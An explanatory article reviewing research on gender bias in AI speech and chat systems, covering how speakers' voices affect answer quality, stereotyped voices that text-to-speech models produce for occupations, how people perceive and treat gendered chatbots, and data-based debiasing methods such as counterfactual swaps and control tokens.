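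Answer quality can also vary with the speaker's gender, though women don't always get the worse answers. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026) compared accents as well as genders. The small model LFMAudio2-1.5B scored higher on the paper's quality measure for Eastern European women's voices (0.77) than for men's (0.65), but its replies to the women were 18 words shorter on average. OmniVinci favoured male voices in five of six accents, by 1% to 4%. Qwen3-Omni was the most stable model.

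A null result may only mean that a model makes little use of the voice. In *Speak Your Mind*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2025) had four models continue a recording as if they were the speaker. The speaker's gender had no significant effect on whether the continuation treated emotion as a weakness or focused on appearance. It did affect how capable the speaker seemed, but only in the one model that could reproduce different people's voices reasonably well. As models get better at capturing voices, some of the null results may disappear.

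Bias also depends on the task. *Voice or Stereotype?* (2026) tested five speech models in three languages and found bias only in tasks that forced the model to commit to the speaker's gender. GPT-4o Audio consistently declines to infer gender from a voice, according to *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026). Yet in Wu and colleagues' test, its decisions differed between male and female voices by 16 points on average. Some of that difference may be random variation, but a speaker's voice may still affect a model's decisions even when the model declines to name the speaker's gender.

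### When should a chatbot adapt?

Using conversations on Weibo, Chen and colleagues argued in 2020 that a chatbot that always talks the same way may seem less natural, because people speak differently to different listeners. Their classifier distinguished four pairings of speaker and listener (woman to woman, woman to man, man to woman and man to man) with an F1 of 0.68. It confused the two mixed pairings fairly often, which fits the theory that people's styles become more alike as they talk to each other.

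They then trained one chatbot with a label for its own gender and another with labels for both its own and the listener's. A classifier identified the first chatbot's gender 76% of the time and the second's 84%, so adding the listener's gender helped the chatbot sound like its assigned gender. This is a benefit only if users want a chatbot that sounds more male or female, and the researchers didn't ask any users in this test.

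The classifier often relied on differences in topic, such as make-up or phone brands. A chatbot that copies this pattern may bring up make-up just because the user is a woman. Chen and colleagues declined to use their classifiers or chatbots in real applications because, they said, gender is hard to detect and getting it wrong harms users.

Asking users for their gender would avoid most wrong guesses, but the stereotype still might not fit them. Women use slightly more supportive language than men on average, but this difference is little help in predicting how a particular woman wants to receive advice on a carbon tax. Neither Pauli and colleagues nor Islam tested whether tailoring made the messages more persuasive, so their results don't show that readers prefer the tailored messages.

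The case for adapting a reply is strongest when the user asks for it. Someone who tells a chatbot to be gentler should get a gentler reply, and the chatbot needn't consider gender to give one. Someone who mentions a "female coworker" hasn't asked for a more affectionate message. In a targeted campaign, a manager can request different messages for men and women, but the voters who receive them haven't agreed to this and usually see only one version.

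Changing a reply's content for men or women needs a better reason than changing its tone does. Replacing "Dear" with "Hey" doesn't change a request to swap shifts. But if a chatbot gives women one argument for a lower voting age and men another, each group misses a reason that may matter to it. Sometimes the content should differ by sex, as with the question about sex chromosomes, but even then the user's voice is a poor basis for choosing the answer. The chatbot can instead explain what is typical for each sex, which takes one more sentence.

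Differences between replies to men and women are hardest to defend when they make the advice worse. A warm tone does not make up for suggesting lower-paid jobs to a woman than to a man with the same degree and experience. Measures of warmth or word variety can miss such cases. Finding them requires a counterfactual swap, which changes only the user's gender and compares the salaries, options and refusals in the two answers.

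## Tests of voices made from written style instructions

The tests so far start with a gender and look at what else the model changes. With speech systems, researchers can instead give an instruction that doesn't mention gender, such as "Act like a nurse", and check whether the voice sounds male or female. The system has to speak in some voice, and most listeners will hear it as one or the other. If nurses nearly always sound like women and fishermen like men, the system has added a gender that the instructions didn't specify.

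The test works only if the system can choose its voice. *Voice or Stereotype?* points out that many spoken chatbots have a single fixed voice, so they would pass the test regardless of what they associate with nurses.

### From an instruction to a voice

An instruction-guided speech system takes a transcript of the words to speak and a style instruction that describes how to speak them. A text encoder, a language model trained earlier on ordinary writing, turns the instruction into lists of numbers. A second model, trained on recordings paired with written descriptions, turns those numbers and the transcript into sound.

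To label the recordings described in *PromptTTS++* (2023), speech experts listened to five clips from each of 404 English speakers and chose words from a preset list, such as "deep", "raspy", "cool" and "sweet". For a similar collection, *LibriTTS-P* (2024), annotators chose from words about gender and vocal strength as well as impressions such as "cute", and the researchers combined the chosen words into one description. If annotators call women's voices "sweet" more often than men's, a system trained on their descriptions will tend to produce a woman's voice when asked for a sweet one.

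The word "nurse" can affect the voice even if it appears in none of the recordings' descriptions. The encoder has already learned from other text which words "nurse" resembles, and if its numbers for "nurse" are close to those for "female", the second model may produce a female voice. A stereotype can therefore come from the descriptions, the encoder, or both.

### Nurses, fishermen and sheriffs

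Kuan and Lee (2025), in *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models*, tested four versions of the open-source system Parler-TTS on 109 occupations. They combined five wordings of each instruction with ten everyday sentences and made ten recordings of each combination, or 500 per occupation. A classifier judged whether each voice was male or female. The classifier agreed with the majority of three listeners on 391 of 400 recordings made without an instruction.

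These are the percentages of female voices for some of the occupations:

| Instruction | Large v1 | Mini v1 | Mini v0.1 | Mini Expresso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Nurse | 99% | 99% | 76% | 97% |
| Childcare worker | 100% | 99% | 49% | 91% |
| Fisherman | 10% | 50% | 15% | 39% |
| Soldier | 73% | 45% | 12% | 36% |
| Sheriff | 99% | 97% | 74% | 96% |
| Manicurist | 61% | 53% | 19% | 63% |

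In all four versions, "nurse" and "childcare worker" produced more female voices than no instruction did. The evidence for male occupations is weaker. Kuan and Lee say that "fisherman" has a consistent male bias across the models, but in Mini Expresso it nearly doubled the share of female voices compared with no instruction. It shows a male bias there only when compared with a set of neutral sentences used as instructions, which produced female voices 64% of the time on average.

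Those neutral sentences are a poor baseline because their results vary widely. In Large v1, a sentence about the sun setting behind mountains gave 37% female voices, while one about clouds parting to reveal a sunset gave 97%. Of the 109 occupations, only fisherman, butcher and barber gave fewer female voices than the sentence about mountains. A statistically significant difference from the average baseline is weak evidence of a stereotype, because an irrelevant sentence can easily produce one too. The strongest evidence comes from Mini v0.1, where no neutral sentence gave more than 34% female voices, but "nurse" gave 76% and "midwife" 87%.

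Some results contradict the stereotypes. Sheriff voices sounded female almost as often as nurse voices did, and in the two v1 models, manicurist voices sounded male more often than voices made with no instruction. This may be partly because text encoders often split rare words into pieces, and "sheriff" begins with "she" and "manicurist" with "man". Kuan and Lee did not test this explanation.

The effect of model size is also mixed. Large v1 (2.2 billion parameters) and Mini v1 (880 million) were trained on the same 45,000 hours of audio. Large v1 gave fishermen and butchers far fewer female voices than Mini v1 did, but gave soldiers, truck drivers and mathematicians more. Training data seems to matter more than size for the default voice. Mini v0.1 is the same size as Mini v1 but was trained on 10,500 hours, and 12% of its voices were female when it had no instruction, compared with 71%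 for Mini v1.

Occupations had no significant effect on speaking speed or on the emotion that another classifier detected, so by these measures a female "nurse" voice didn't also have a sadder or gentler delivery. Listeners may still hear other differences, such as in the attractiveness and dominance that *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (2026) studies.

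### When the job is only in the script

A system may respond differently when the occupation is in the words it has to speak. Puhach, Payberah and Székely (2025) tested this in *Who Gets the Mic?* with Bark, a speech system that picks a voice if the user doesn't choose one. They gave Bark sentences such as "I work as a developer. I argued with the designer", covering 26 occupations, and generated speech for each sentence ten times.

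Bark showed no systematic bias. It gave female voices to stereotypically male and female occupations about equally often, although it usually matched the voice to the name when speakers introduced themselves as David or Anna. Across two runs, it consistently gave "mechanic" a male voice and "teacher", "librarian" and "hairdresser" female voices, but it also gave female voices to "CEO", "analyst" and "cook".

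These individual preferences may be mostly chance. Puhach and colleagues counted an occupation as leaning towards one gender if at least seven of its ten voices had that gender. If each voice were equally likely to be male or female, an occupation would meet this threshold about a third of the time. About nine of the 26 occupations would then appear gendered by chance, and the first analysis found nine. Ten recordings per sentence are enough to detect a strong overall pattern, like the one for nurses in Parler-TTS, but too few to conclude much about analysts.

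Bark did respond to words with gendered associations. It produced female voices in 65% of recordings with "female" words and 50% of those with "male" words. Some of these words, such as "housewife", state a gender, but "fussy" and "prissy" do not, and both consistently produced female voices.

### Combining status, career and personality

Real instructions often describe more than a job. In *The Binding Effect*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how several descriptions combine, using VoxInstruct, PromptTTS++ and two sizes of Parler-TTS. They used 69 descriptors: one for high status, one for low status, 27 careers and 40 personality words, eight for each of the "Big Five" personality traits. Hung-yi Lee co-wrote both this paper and the one with Kuan.

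The researchers combined each descriptor with ten instruction templates and ten gender-neutral transcripts, giving 100 recordings. A classifier judged the voices, and a manual check of 1,330 recordings agreed with it 95% of the time. These are the shares of female voices for single descriptors:

| Descriptor | VoxInstruct | PromptTTS++ | Parler-Large | Parler-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High status | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
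| Low status | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Female-leaning careers | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Male-leaning careers | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Neurotic personality words | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The "female-leaning" careers, such as midwife, are those for which the systems themselves tended to produce female voices. The male-leaning ones include electrician. Chen and colleagues say that VoxInstruct's results also follow traditional stereotypes, but its two career groups differ by only three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

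VoxInstruct and Parler-Large gave more female voices for high status than for low status, contrary to the stereotype that powerful people are men. PromptTTS++ gave male voices for all eight words describing neurotic traits, including "tense", despite the stereotype that women are anxious and emotional. It also gave nearly all male voices for most other personality words, such as "cooperative" (10% female), so it probably doesn't associate men with anxiety in particular.

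### Measuring how the cues interact

To measure whether two descriptors affect each other, Chen and colleagues convert the share of female voices P into log-odds:

L = ln [P / (1 − P)]

Log-odds are zero when half the voices are female, positive when most are female and negative when most are male. If two cues act independently, their log-odds should add up. The interaction term is the difference between the actual result and that sum:

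I = L(both) − [L(first) + L(second)]

In Parler-Large, 83% of voices are female with high status alone (log-odds of 1.59), and 99% are female with a female-leaning career alone (4.60). If these effects added, the log-odds with both would be 6.18, or 99.8% female voices. The actual share with both is 91% (2.31), so the interaction term is 2.31 − 6.18, or about −3.9.

For high-status people in women's jobs, 91% of the voices are still female, so the term of −3.9 does not mean that the system has a special stereotype pushing these voices strongly towards male. On the log-odds scale, going from 99% to 99.8% is as big a step as going from 50% to 83%, so the formula predicts a large effect of high status where there is almost no room for one, which Chen and colleagues call saturation.

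The ceiling explains only part of the term. If the share had stayed at 0.99, the term would be −1.6. The actual share, 0.91, is halfway between the two separate results, so the system may be averaging the cues. The formula also assumes the system would produce equal numbers of male and female voices without any cue. Kuan and Lee found 76% female voices for what appears to be the same model, and adding the two cues counts that default twice. Counting it once would shrink the term to about −2.7.

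In PromptTTS++, adding status and personality to a job title can reverse the usual gender of the voice. "Nurse" alone gives a female voice 99% of the time, but a reckless, high-status nurse gets one only 17% of the time. Averages for similar combinations suggest that the reversal depends on high status. Female-leaning careers gave 40% female voices with high status and 17% when a male-leaning personality word was also added. With the personality word alone, or with that word and low status, they gave 100%. Someone who tested only "nurse" would wrongly conclude that the system always gives nurses female voices.

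Chen and colleagues conclude that male-leaning cues systematically override female-leaning ones in PromptTTS++, but their results include an exception. Low status, a male-leaning career and a male-leaning personality word each produced mostly male voices on its own, but combining all three produced 64% female voices.

The interaction terms for this system are also hard to trust. High status and a male-leaning personality word each gave 0% female voices, as did the two together, yet their interaction term is +4.60, which suggests a strong push towards female voices. Log-odds are undefined at zero, but replacing each zero with 0.01 reproduces the published figure. With that replacement, adding the two cues' separate effects in log-odds predicts a share below 0.01, and the interaction term is the gap between that prediction and the 0.01 entered for the two cues together.

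This error also affects the three-cue term, because its formula subtracts the terms for each pair of cues. The published value for high status, a female-leaning career and a male-leaning personality word is −5.78, and 4.60 of that comes from the pair that gave only male voices. The fall from 99% to 17% is better evidence than the three-cue term.

### Recordings or text encoders?

Chen and colleagues attribute the bias to the speech recordings and the text encoders. Unequal amounts of male and female speech do not explain the default voices well. Women account for about 44% of the training hours for each of the four Parler-TTS versions that Kuan and Lee tested, yet the share of female voices without an instruction ranged from 12% to 76%.

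The written descriptions of the recordings could matter more. In the PromptTTS++ data, "expressive" appears 15% more often with male speakers, and the system produced a male voice for "expressive" 75% of the time. But many of the words that led to a biased voice never appear in those descriptions, so their association with gender must come from somewhere else.

The researchers tested whether the encoders' numbers for each descriptor were closer to those for female words or male words, with a positive score meaning closer to female words. PromptTTS++ uses the encoder BERT, and BERT's scores fit the voices well: 1.67 for female-leaning careers and −1.71 for male-leaning ones. Neurotic words scored −2.09, the closest to male words of the five personality groups, which may explain why they got male voices.

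The encoder's associations match the voices much less well in Parler-TTS. Its encoder, Flan-T5, places male-leaning careers closer to female words (4.16) than it places female-leaning careers (1.65), but the voices show the opposite pattern. Parler-Large and Parler-Mini use the same encoder, yet low status gave 25% female voices in one and 75% in the other. The encoder is therefore a plausible main cause in PromptTTS++, but it can't explain all the results. A direct test would replace the encoder and retrain the system on the same recordings.

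### Asking for diversity

The abstract of *The Binding Effect* says that generic requests for diversity are not enough to override these patterns. The paper reports no experiment on this, and its conclusion leaves fixing the bias through instructions to future work. The evidence comes from Kuan and Lee, who added three different phrases to the instructions for 27 occupations. These are the resulting shares of female voices:

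| Occupation and model | Original | "paying attention to diversity" | "recognizing that this occupation can be male or female" | Anyone can do the job "irrespective of their gender" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician, Large v1 | 63% | 76% | 90% | 100% |
| Nurse, Large v1 | 99% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Electrician, Mini v0.1 | 10% | 12% | 98% | 47% |
| Nurse, Mini v0.1 | 76% | 62% | 95% | 65% |

With the second phrase, Mini v0.1 produced between 92% and 99% female voices for each of the 27 occupations. This nearly removed the differences between occupations, so the results would pass a test for equal output across jobs, even though almost no male voices remained. The system may have responded only to the word "female" and not to the rest of the phrase.

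The percentages are a safer guide than Kuan and Lee's summary scores, which can hide this. Kuan and Lee say a positive score means less bias, but the score for nurses in this case is positive even though the share of female voices rose from 76% to 95%, further from the 12% the model gave without an instruction.

The third phrase worked best in Mini v0.1, cutting the gap between electricians and nurses from 66 percentage points to 18 while keeping a mix of voices. In Large v1, the same phrase made nearly every electrician and nurse sound female.

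## Experiments on how people read a gendered style

Classifiers and judge models did most of the scoring in the tests so far, and people served mainly as a check on them, like the two volunteers who noticed the soldier and the childcare in DASC's replies. But the concern about gendered styles is their effect on the people who read or hear them. Those people may recognise a style as male or female, treat the chatbot differently because of it, and come away believing the stereotype more firmly. Researchers have good evidence that people recognise the styles and treat the chatbot differently, but very little evidence about whether the stereotype is strengthened.

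### Seven settings from masculine to feminine

In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) tested recognition in a preregistered experiment with 1,060 US adults. Each participant had five three-minute text chats with the same model, either GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. The researchers excluded failed chats, which left 5,264 chats.

Before each chat, the software randomly picked a number from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine) and put it in the model's instructions. The number was meant to shape the model's tone, wording and communication style, but the instructions included no examples of masculine or feminine writing. The model could not state a gender, use emojis or write more than 200 characters at a time. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. After each chat, they rated the model on the same scale and explained their rating.

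| Setting | Average rating | Standard deviation | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, very masculine | 1.76 | 1.44 | 2 |
| 1, moderately masculine | 1.98 | 1.36 | 2 |
| 2, slightly masculine | 2.27 | 1.40 | 2 |
| 3, neither | 2.73 | 1.30 | 3 |
| 4, slightly feminine | 3.52 | 1.34 | 3 |
| 5, moderately feminine | 3.88 | 1.45 | 4 |
| 6, very feminine | 4.27 | 1.49 | 5 |

The average rating rose at every step, so people noticed the style. But the averages spanned only about two and a half points, while the settings spanned six. On average, people rated a "very feminine" chat as little more than slightly feminine.

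Some of this compression is unavoidable because the scale ends at "very feminine", so someone who misjudges a "very feminine" chat can only rate it too low. If a third of the readers chose at random and everyone else gave the number in the instructions, the average would be 5, not 6. The median of 5 shows that at least half of the ratings were "moderately feminine" or higher, and that some much lower ones pulled the average down. Fadaei and colleagues add that people may understand "very" and "slightly" differently, and that some seemed reluctant to endorse a stereotype.

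Even so, readers could easily tell the two ends of the scale apart. If the ratings roughly follow bell curves, a random "very feminine" chat would be rated more feminine than a random "very masculine" one about 89 times in 100. On the same assumption, the averages that Leaper and Ayres found imply that a random real woman would use more supportive speech than a random real man about 53 times in 100. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first measures an impression and the second a behaviour. Still, the models, given only a number, produced a contrast that readers could detect in three minutes.

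### "Neither" came across as slightly masculine

When the instructions asked for language that was neither masculine nor feminine, the average rating was 2.73, slightly to the masculine side of the neutral midpoint of 3. The same average would result if about one chat in four were rated one step more masculine than the midpoint and the rest were rated neutral. The lean is small, but with 737 chats at this setting, it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

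The biggest step in the table is from "neither" to "slightly feminine", which moved the average by 0.79 points. The step from "neither" to "slightly masculine" moved it by only 0.46. The two extremes are almost equally far from the middle of the scale, so it is the neutral setting that is off-centre.

There are at least two possible explanations. The models may treat a slightly masculine way of writing as neutral, or readers may imagine an AI as male unless something suggests otherwise. The experiment can't separate these, because the ratings could reflect both the models' writing and the participants' assumptions. Women rated the neutral chats as slightly more masculine than men did, which suggests that the ratings depend partly on the reader, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The result also doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot sounds masculine, because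 the instructions in this experiment described a whole scale of gendered language before asking for the middle of it.

### What people took as a sign of gender

Each chat was also about sports, relationships, commuting or nothing in particular. For all three models, with the masculine settings, people rated chats about sports as the most masculine and chats about relationships as the least. The topic made less difference with the more feminine settings. In Dinan and colleagues' terms, the gender people associate with a topic affected their judgement of the speaker's gender. The models may also have written differently about sports, so the ratings alone don't show how much of the effect came from the readers.

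GPT-5.5 generally came across as less masculine than the other two models when it was meant to sound masculine, and Mistral came across as the most feminine when the models were meant to sound feminine. Mistral's chats averaged 6.9 exchanges, compared with about 5 for the other two, so its readers had more text in which to notice a style.

With the feminine settings, the models wrote longer messages that included "aww", "oooh", "sweetie" and "darling". Some participants found this warm and cheerful, while others found it annoying or felt treated like a child. With the masculine settings, the messages were shorter and more direct. People called them logical or to the point, but also blunt or rude. One participant described a "very masculine" Mistral as a "gym bro".

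The models were instructed to express gender only through style, but participants also judged the chatbot's gender by what it knew or liked. One participant rated a "very feminine" chatbot as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts, which made it sound like her husband or brother. Another first treated football as a masculine cue, then wrote, "then again, I watched a football game yesterday too and I'm a woman". A third chose the midpoint of the scale because both men and women can enjoy basketball.

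These comments show that people can notice a stereotype in their own judgement and correct for it. Fadaei and colleagues chose them as illustrations and did not count them, so nobody knows how many participants did this.

The experiment's main weakness as evidence about everyday use is that participants knew before each chat that they would have to rate gender, so they were looking for it. In ordinary use, people may form such impressions without being asked or may never think about gender, and a rating scale can't show which happens.

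### Chatbots that nobody gave a gender

People also assign a gender to chatbots whose designers specified none. Vanderlyn, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *It seemed like an annoying woman*, had 127 people use one of three versions of a chatbot that gave information in an emotionally expressive way. The versions differed in language style, which affected the gender users projected onto the chatbot and how human and likable it seemed. A developer who adjusts only the style can therefore change the chatbot's apparent gender by accident.

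What a chatbot does also affects which gender people assign to it. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024) reviews earlier work which found that people see ChatGPT as male by default, but that this can reverse when researchers emphasise its ability to give emotional support. Fadaei and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found a similar male default for gender-neutral chatbots, which varied with the chatbot's occupation. These findings fit the slightly masculine rating of the "neither" setting. They also suggest that emotional support is enough to make some people think of a woman, even without gendered wording.

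### Condescending and friendly chatbots

A chatbot's style can also affect male and female users differently. In the master's thesis *Mansplainable AI*, Nova (2024) gave 108 people a task to do with one of three OpenAI-based chatbots. One had instructions to "mansplain" (explain things in the overconfident, condescending way that some men use with women), one had instructions to be compassionate, and one was a default version.

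Participants found the mansplaining chatbot more dominant and patronising, and less warm and respectful, which mostly confirms that the instructions worked. Women in particular felt that the mansplaining chatbot believed it knew more than they did, and they found the default chatbot more confident than men did.

The second result matters more for ordinary products, because nobody had told the default chatbot to be condescending. But the evidence is weak. The 108 participants were split across three chatbots, which left only about 36 per version, and fewer once Nova divided them by gender. The questionnaire also had five sets of statements, which made it more likely that a gender difference would appear in at least one of them by chance. The three versions differed in manner but not in gender, so the thesis can't show whether the same condescension would seem different coming from a chatbot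 labelled female.

It would be easy to conclude that women should get warmer replies. Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, offer some evidence against this. Participants had to find an embassy on a map with the help of a friendly chatbot or a direct one, both of which followed the same route. The friendly version left people more satisfied with the communication, and they found the embassy more often than those with the direct version. There was no significant evidence that its benefit depended on the user's gender. This doesn't prove that men and women react identically, since a small difference could have escaped the test, but it gives developers no reason to choose warmth by gender. (People who got plain written directions and no chatbot did best of all.)

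### How people treat a female or male label

Bazazi and colleagues studied behaviour instead of impressions by having 402 people in the UK play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each player gets 70 points if both cooperate and 30 if both refuse. If only one refuses, that player gets 100. The points were worth real money.

Each participant met eight partners, one at a time. A label described each partner as a human or an AI bot, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender, but the software chose every partner's move at random. Participants also predicted what each partner would do, so a refusal to cooperate showed distrust if they expected the partner to refuse, and exploitation if they expected the partner to cooperate.

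People cooperated more with partners labelled female than with those labelled male, whether the partner was supposedly human (62% against 39%) or an AI (55% against 40%). The gap was smaller for AI partners (15 percentage points) than for supposedly human ones (23).

Bazazi and colleagues emphasise that participants tended to exploit partners labelled female. Nearly half of all refusals to cooperate with them (48.6%) were exploitation, compared with 18.4% for partners labelled male. The share was highest for female AI partners. But these are shares of refusals, and participants refused female partners less often to begin with. The published percentages also allow a calculation for all games, with human and AI partners combined:

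| Partner's label | Participant cooperated | Participant expected cooperation | Participant exploited the partner | Exploited, out of games where they expected cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 59% | 73% | 20% | 28% |
| Male | 40% | 40% | 11% | 28% |
| Non-binary | 50% | 66% | 22% | 34% |
| No gender | 49% | 61% | 19% | 31% |

Participants exploited female partners in about 20% of games, nearly twice as often as male partners but no more often than partners with a non-binary label. A partner counted as exploited only if the participant had expected them to cooperate, and participants expected cooperation from far more women than men. This explains the gap between men and women, because once participants expected a partner to cooperate, they were equally likely to exploit a man or a woman.

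The stereotype seems to affect what people expect from a partner rather than how greedy they are. Bazazi and colleagues consider the expectation justified because women tend to cooperate more than men, but participants greatly exaggerated the difference. They expected cooperation from 73% of female partners and 40% of male ones, a gap of 33 points. When participants played against partners described as human, the women cooperated 53.9% of the time and the men 49.2%, a gap of about 5 points.

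The paper's abstract also needs correcting on distrust. According to the abstract, people distrusted male-labelled AI more than male-labelled humans, but in the results section, distrust was highest towards male-labelled humans.

These partners wrote no messages, so the experiment shows the effect of a gender label rather than a gendered style. It also used single games between players with no history, whereas someone who has talked to a female-voiced assistant for a year has had plenty of time to form expectations based on its behavior.

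### Do styled replies reinforce stereotypes?

A chatbot "reinforces" a stereotype in the strong sense only if people believe the stereotype more after using it than they otherwise would. Neither the chat-rating study nor the game experiment measured this. Fadaei and colleagues asked participants about the chatbot, not about men and women in general. Bazazi and colleagues surveyed participants' attitudes towards AI after the games, but did not test whether their views of women had changed. They write only that discriminating against gendered AI could foster harmful habits. Trinity College Dublin's press release about the experiment, *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI* (2025), likewise presents reinforcement as a risk.

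A proper test would randomly assign people to a chatbot with a gendered style or to the unconditioned model. It would measure their beliefs about men and women before and after, and calculate

effect = (styled after − styled before) − (control after − control before).

Suppose agreement with a set of stereotypes rises from 20 to 26 out of 100 in the group that reads gendered replies, and from 20 to 24 in the control group. The effect of the style is 2 points, because the other 4 come from something else, such as answering the same questions twice. The researchers would then need to ask again weeks later, since a rise that fades by the next day has hardly reinforced the stereotypes.

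No published experiment with all of these features has turned up for chatbots that write in a gendered style. Voice assistants have been studied more. Fadaei and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Steeds, Claudy and colleagues that investigates "stereotype spillover" from gendered voice agents, which is the effect in question. They cite it for the general point that gendered cues affect how people respond to AI, and do not report whether the participants' stereotypes changed.

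*Gender stereotypes and voice assistants* (2023) describes two online experiments, with 140 and 397 people, on whether a male, female or ambiguous voice activates gender stereotypes. The results were mixed, with signs that the voice had a small effect but no sign that the conversation topic did. Activating a stereotype means bringing it to mind, which can happen without making a person believe it more.

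*From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025) comes closer, because it measures people's own bias and has a control group. Some participants saw stereotypes, and others saw one of two kinds of automated message designed to counter them. When asked openly, participants agreed only weakly with gender stereotypes, averaging 17 out of 100. The researchers therefore also used a covert method, in which people say how many of five statements they agree with but not which ones, so that nobody has to admit to agreeing with the stereotype among them. This method revealed more bias, but the group that had seen stereotypes showed the least. Among participants aged 35 or under, those who had seen the counter-messages showed more bias than the stereotype and control groups.

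This result is the opposite of what reinforcement predicts. Perhaps people who saw a blatant stereotype reacted against it, as the football watcher did. The result gives reason to doubt reinforcement but does not refute it, because counting statements is an imprecise way to measure one belief and the participants were not chatting with a styled chatbot.

The best evidence that AI-written language can change a judgement comes from research on hiring. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026), 672 people compared two equally qualified candidates, Jennifer and John, for a financial analyst job. Participants wrote about 150 words on each candidate with a tool that suggested phrases. The suggestions for John were always neutral, while those for Jennifer were neutral, stereotypically female ("warm and friendly") or stereotypically male ("courageous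 and decisive").

Compared with neutral suggestions, female suggestions raised the share of words about warmth in participants' evaluations by 3 percentage points, or between four and five extra words in a 150-word evaluation. Male suggestions raised the share of words about competence by the same amount. Male suggestions also led participants to rate Jennifer as more competent and choose her more often to lead a difficult project, and they closed the salary gap between her and John. But participants became less keen to work with her, and their hiring choices did not change significantly.

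Testing for reinforcement means comparing the stereotypically female suggestions with the neutral ones, and participants gave John the higher salary with both. Language that went against the stereotype changed judgements most clearly. Participants judged Jennifer in the same session, with their own evaluations in front of them as notes, so they may have been staying consistent with what they had just written about one woman without changing their minds about women.

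People might also imitate a chatbot's gendered style without changing their beliefs. Derner and colleagues found only limited signs that users started to write like the friendly or direct chatbot. The task was short and users wanted directions, so the result is weak evidence about people who talk to a companion chatbot every evening.

UNESCO has complained that assistants help to normalise verbal abuse, which is a claim about behaviour. UKRI's *Designing conversational assistants to reduce gender bias*, a page from Britain's public research funder, reports that a team at Heriot-Watt University found abuse in 5% of interactions with the team's own chatbots, most often sexual harassment. This shows that some people abuse assistants, but to show that the abuse spreads to people, researchers would have to observe how the same users later treat other humans. The page lists UNESCO's claim as something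 still to explore.

*Exploring Gender Biases in Language Patterns of Human-Conversational Agent Conversations* (2024) proposes a laboratory experiment in which people work with an agent that either fits a gender stereotype, such as a female personal assistant, or contradicts one, such as a female technology expert. The experiment would measure changes in their attitudes to gender, and then how they communicate with the next partner they meet.

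## Mitigation through data and training

Most methods of training a less stereotyped chatbot go back to *Queens are Powerful too* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2019). They worked with LIGHT, a set of conversations that paid workers wrote while playing characters in a fantasy world. Each character has a short self-description. Farmer Bob's wife describes helping him every day on the farm, while Bob describes how he loves being close to the earth and doesn't mention a wife.

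The LIGHT dataset had 258 male and 159 female characters, plus 1,460 with no stated gender. The characters' self-descriptions mentioned men 1,238 times and women 439 times. In the conversations, 73% of the gendered words were masculine, compared with 59% in DailyDialog. A chatbot trained on LIGHT exaggerated the imbalance. Even where all the gendered words in the human reply were feminine, 78% of those in the chatbot's replies were masculine. In one reply, the chatbot introduced itself as Abigail, "the king of this kingdom".

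Screening for offensive text would not have helped much. Three annotators checked every self-description. Just over 2% drew an objection from at least one of them, and the example of farmer Bob's wife drew none.

### Swaps, new conversations and four bins

The simplest remedy was a counterfactual swap. For every conversation with a gendered word, a program added a copy in which it swapped each word on a list with its counterpart, such as "grandmother" with "grandfather". For example, LIGHT's queen spends her days doing embroidery and talking with the ladies. In the copy, the speaker would talk with the gentlemen, so embroidery would also appear alongside words for men. The method can produce ungrammatical sentences, and it misses gendered words that aren't on the list, such as "hag" and "wench", which are common in LIGHT.

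Dinan and colleagues also paid workers to rewrite existing characters with the opposite gender and to invent new ones, starting from examples such as "I am a woman passionate about exploring a world I have not yet seen." Although the instructions asked for diverse characters, the workers invented three times as many men as women, so the researchers discarded the new male characters. They then collected 507 new conversations, about 6% of the original amount, and told the writers to assume that men and women were equal in the characters' world.

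The last remedy used control tokens. A program sorted every reply into one of four bins according to the gendered words in it, and the chatbot saw the bin as a token during training. (The first two examples below are the chatbot's own and the others are invented.)

| Gendered words in the reply | Share of test replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | "No, I don't remember." |
| Feminine only | 8% | "I am the queen's daughter!" |
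| Masculine only | 27% | "My father serves the king." |
| Both | 5% | "The king and queen are waiting." |

The next table compares the remedies. The last column measures how many words the chatbot's replies share with the human ones.

| Training | Gendered words, where the human reply had none | Masculine share of gendered words, where the human reply had only feminine ones | Overlap with human replies (F1, out of 100) |
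|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 2.37% | 78% | 11.42 |
| Swapped copies | 0.88% | 56% | 11.62 |
| New conversations | 2.76% | 72% | 10.44 |
| Control tokens | 0.14% | 3% | 11.38 |
| All three | 0.14% | 7% | 11.99 |

In the paper's own figures, the new conversations alone increased the number of unneeded gendered words and reduced the overlap. This contradicts the claim in its text that every method improved every measure.

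The control tokens look far better than the other methods partly because, in this test, they gave the chatbot the bin of the real human reply. The bin indicated when to use feminine words, which the chatbots without tokens had no way to determine. Nobody knows the right bin in ordinary use, so a fairer test is to ask for no gendered words every time. In that test, the combined model used almost none (about 0.2%), and its overlap was 11.61, still slightly above the original model's.

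People who judged this setting found it harder to guess the speaker's gender than with the original chatbot, and found the conversations just as engaging. With the bins set to match the human replies, a classifier marked 10.4% of the combined model's replies as offensive, compared with 14.3% for the original chatbot and 13.0% for the human writers.

The method works as intended, but like other methods based on word lists, it misses stereotypes that use none of the listed words. If a girl in LIGHT says only that she cleans and cooks dinner, the method puts her reply in the "none" bin. The "none" setting also doesn't help a developer who wants a recognisably female style.

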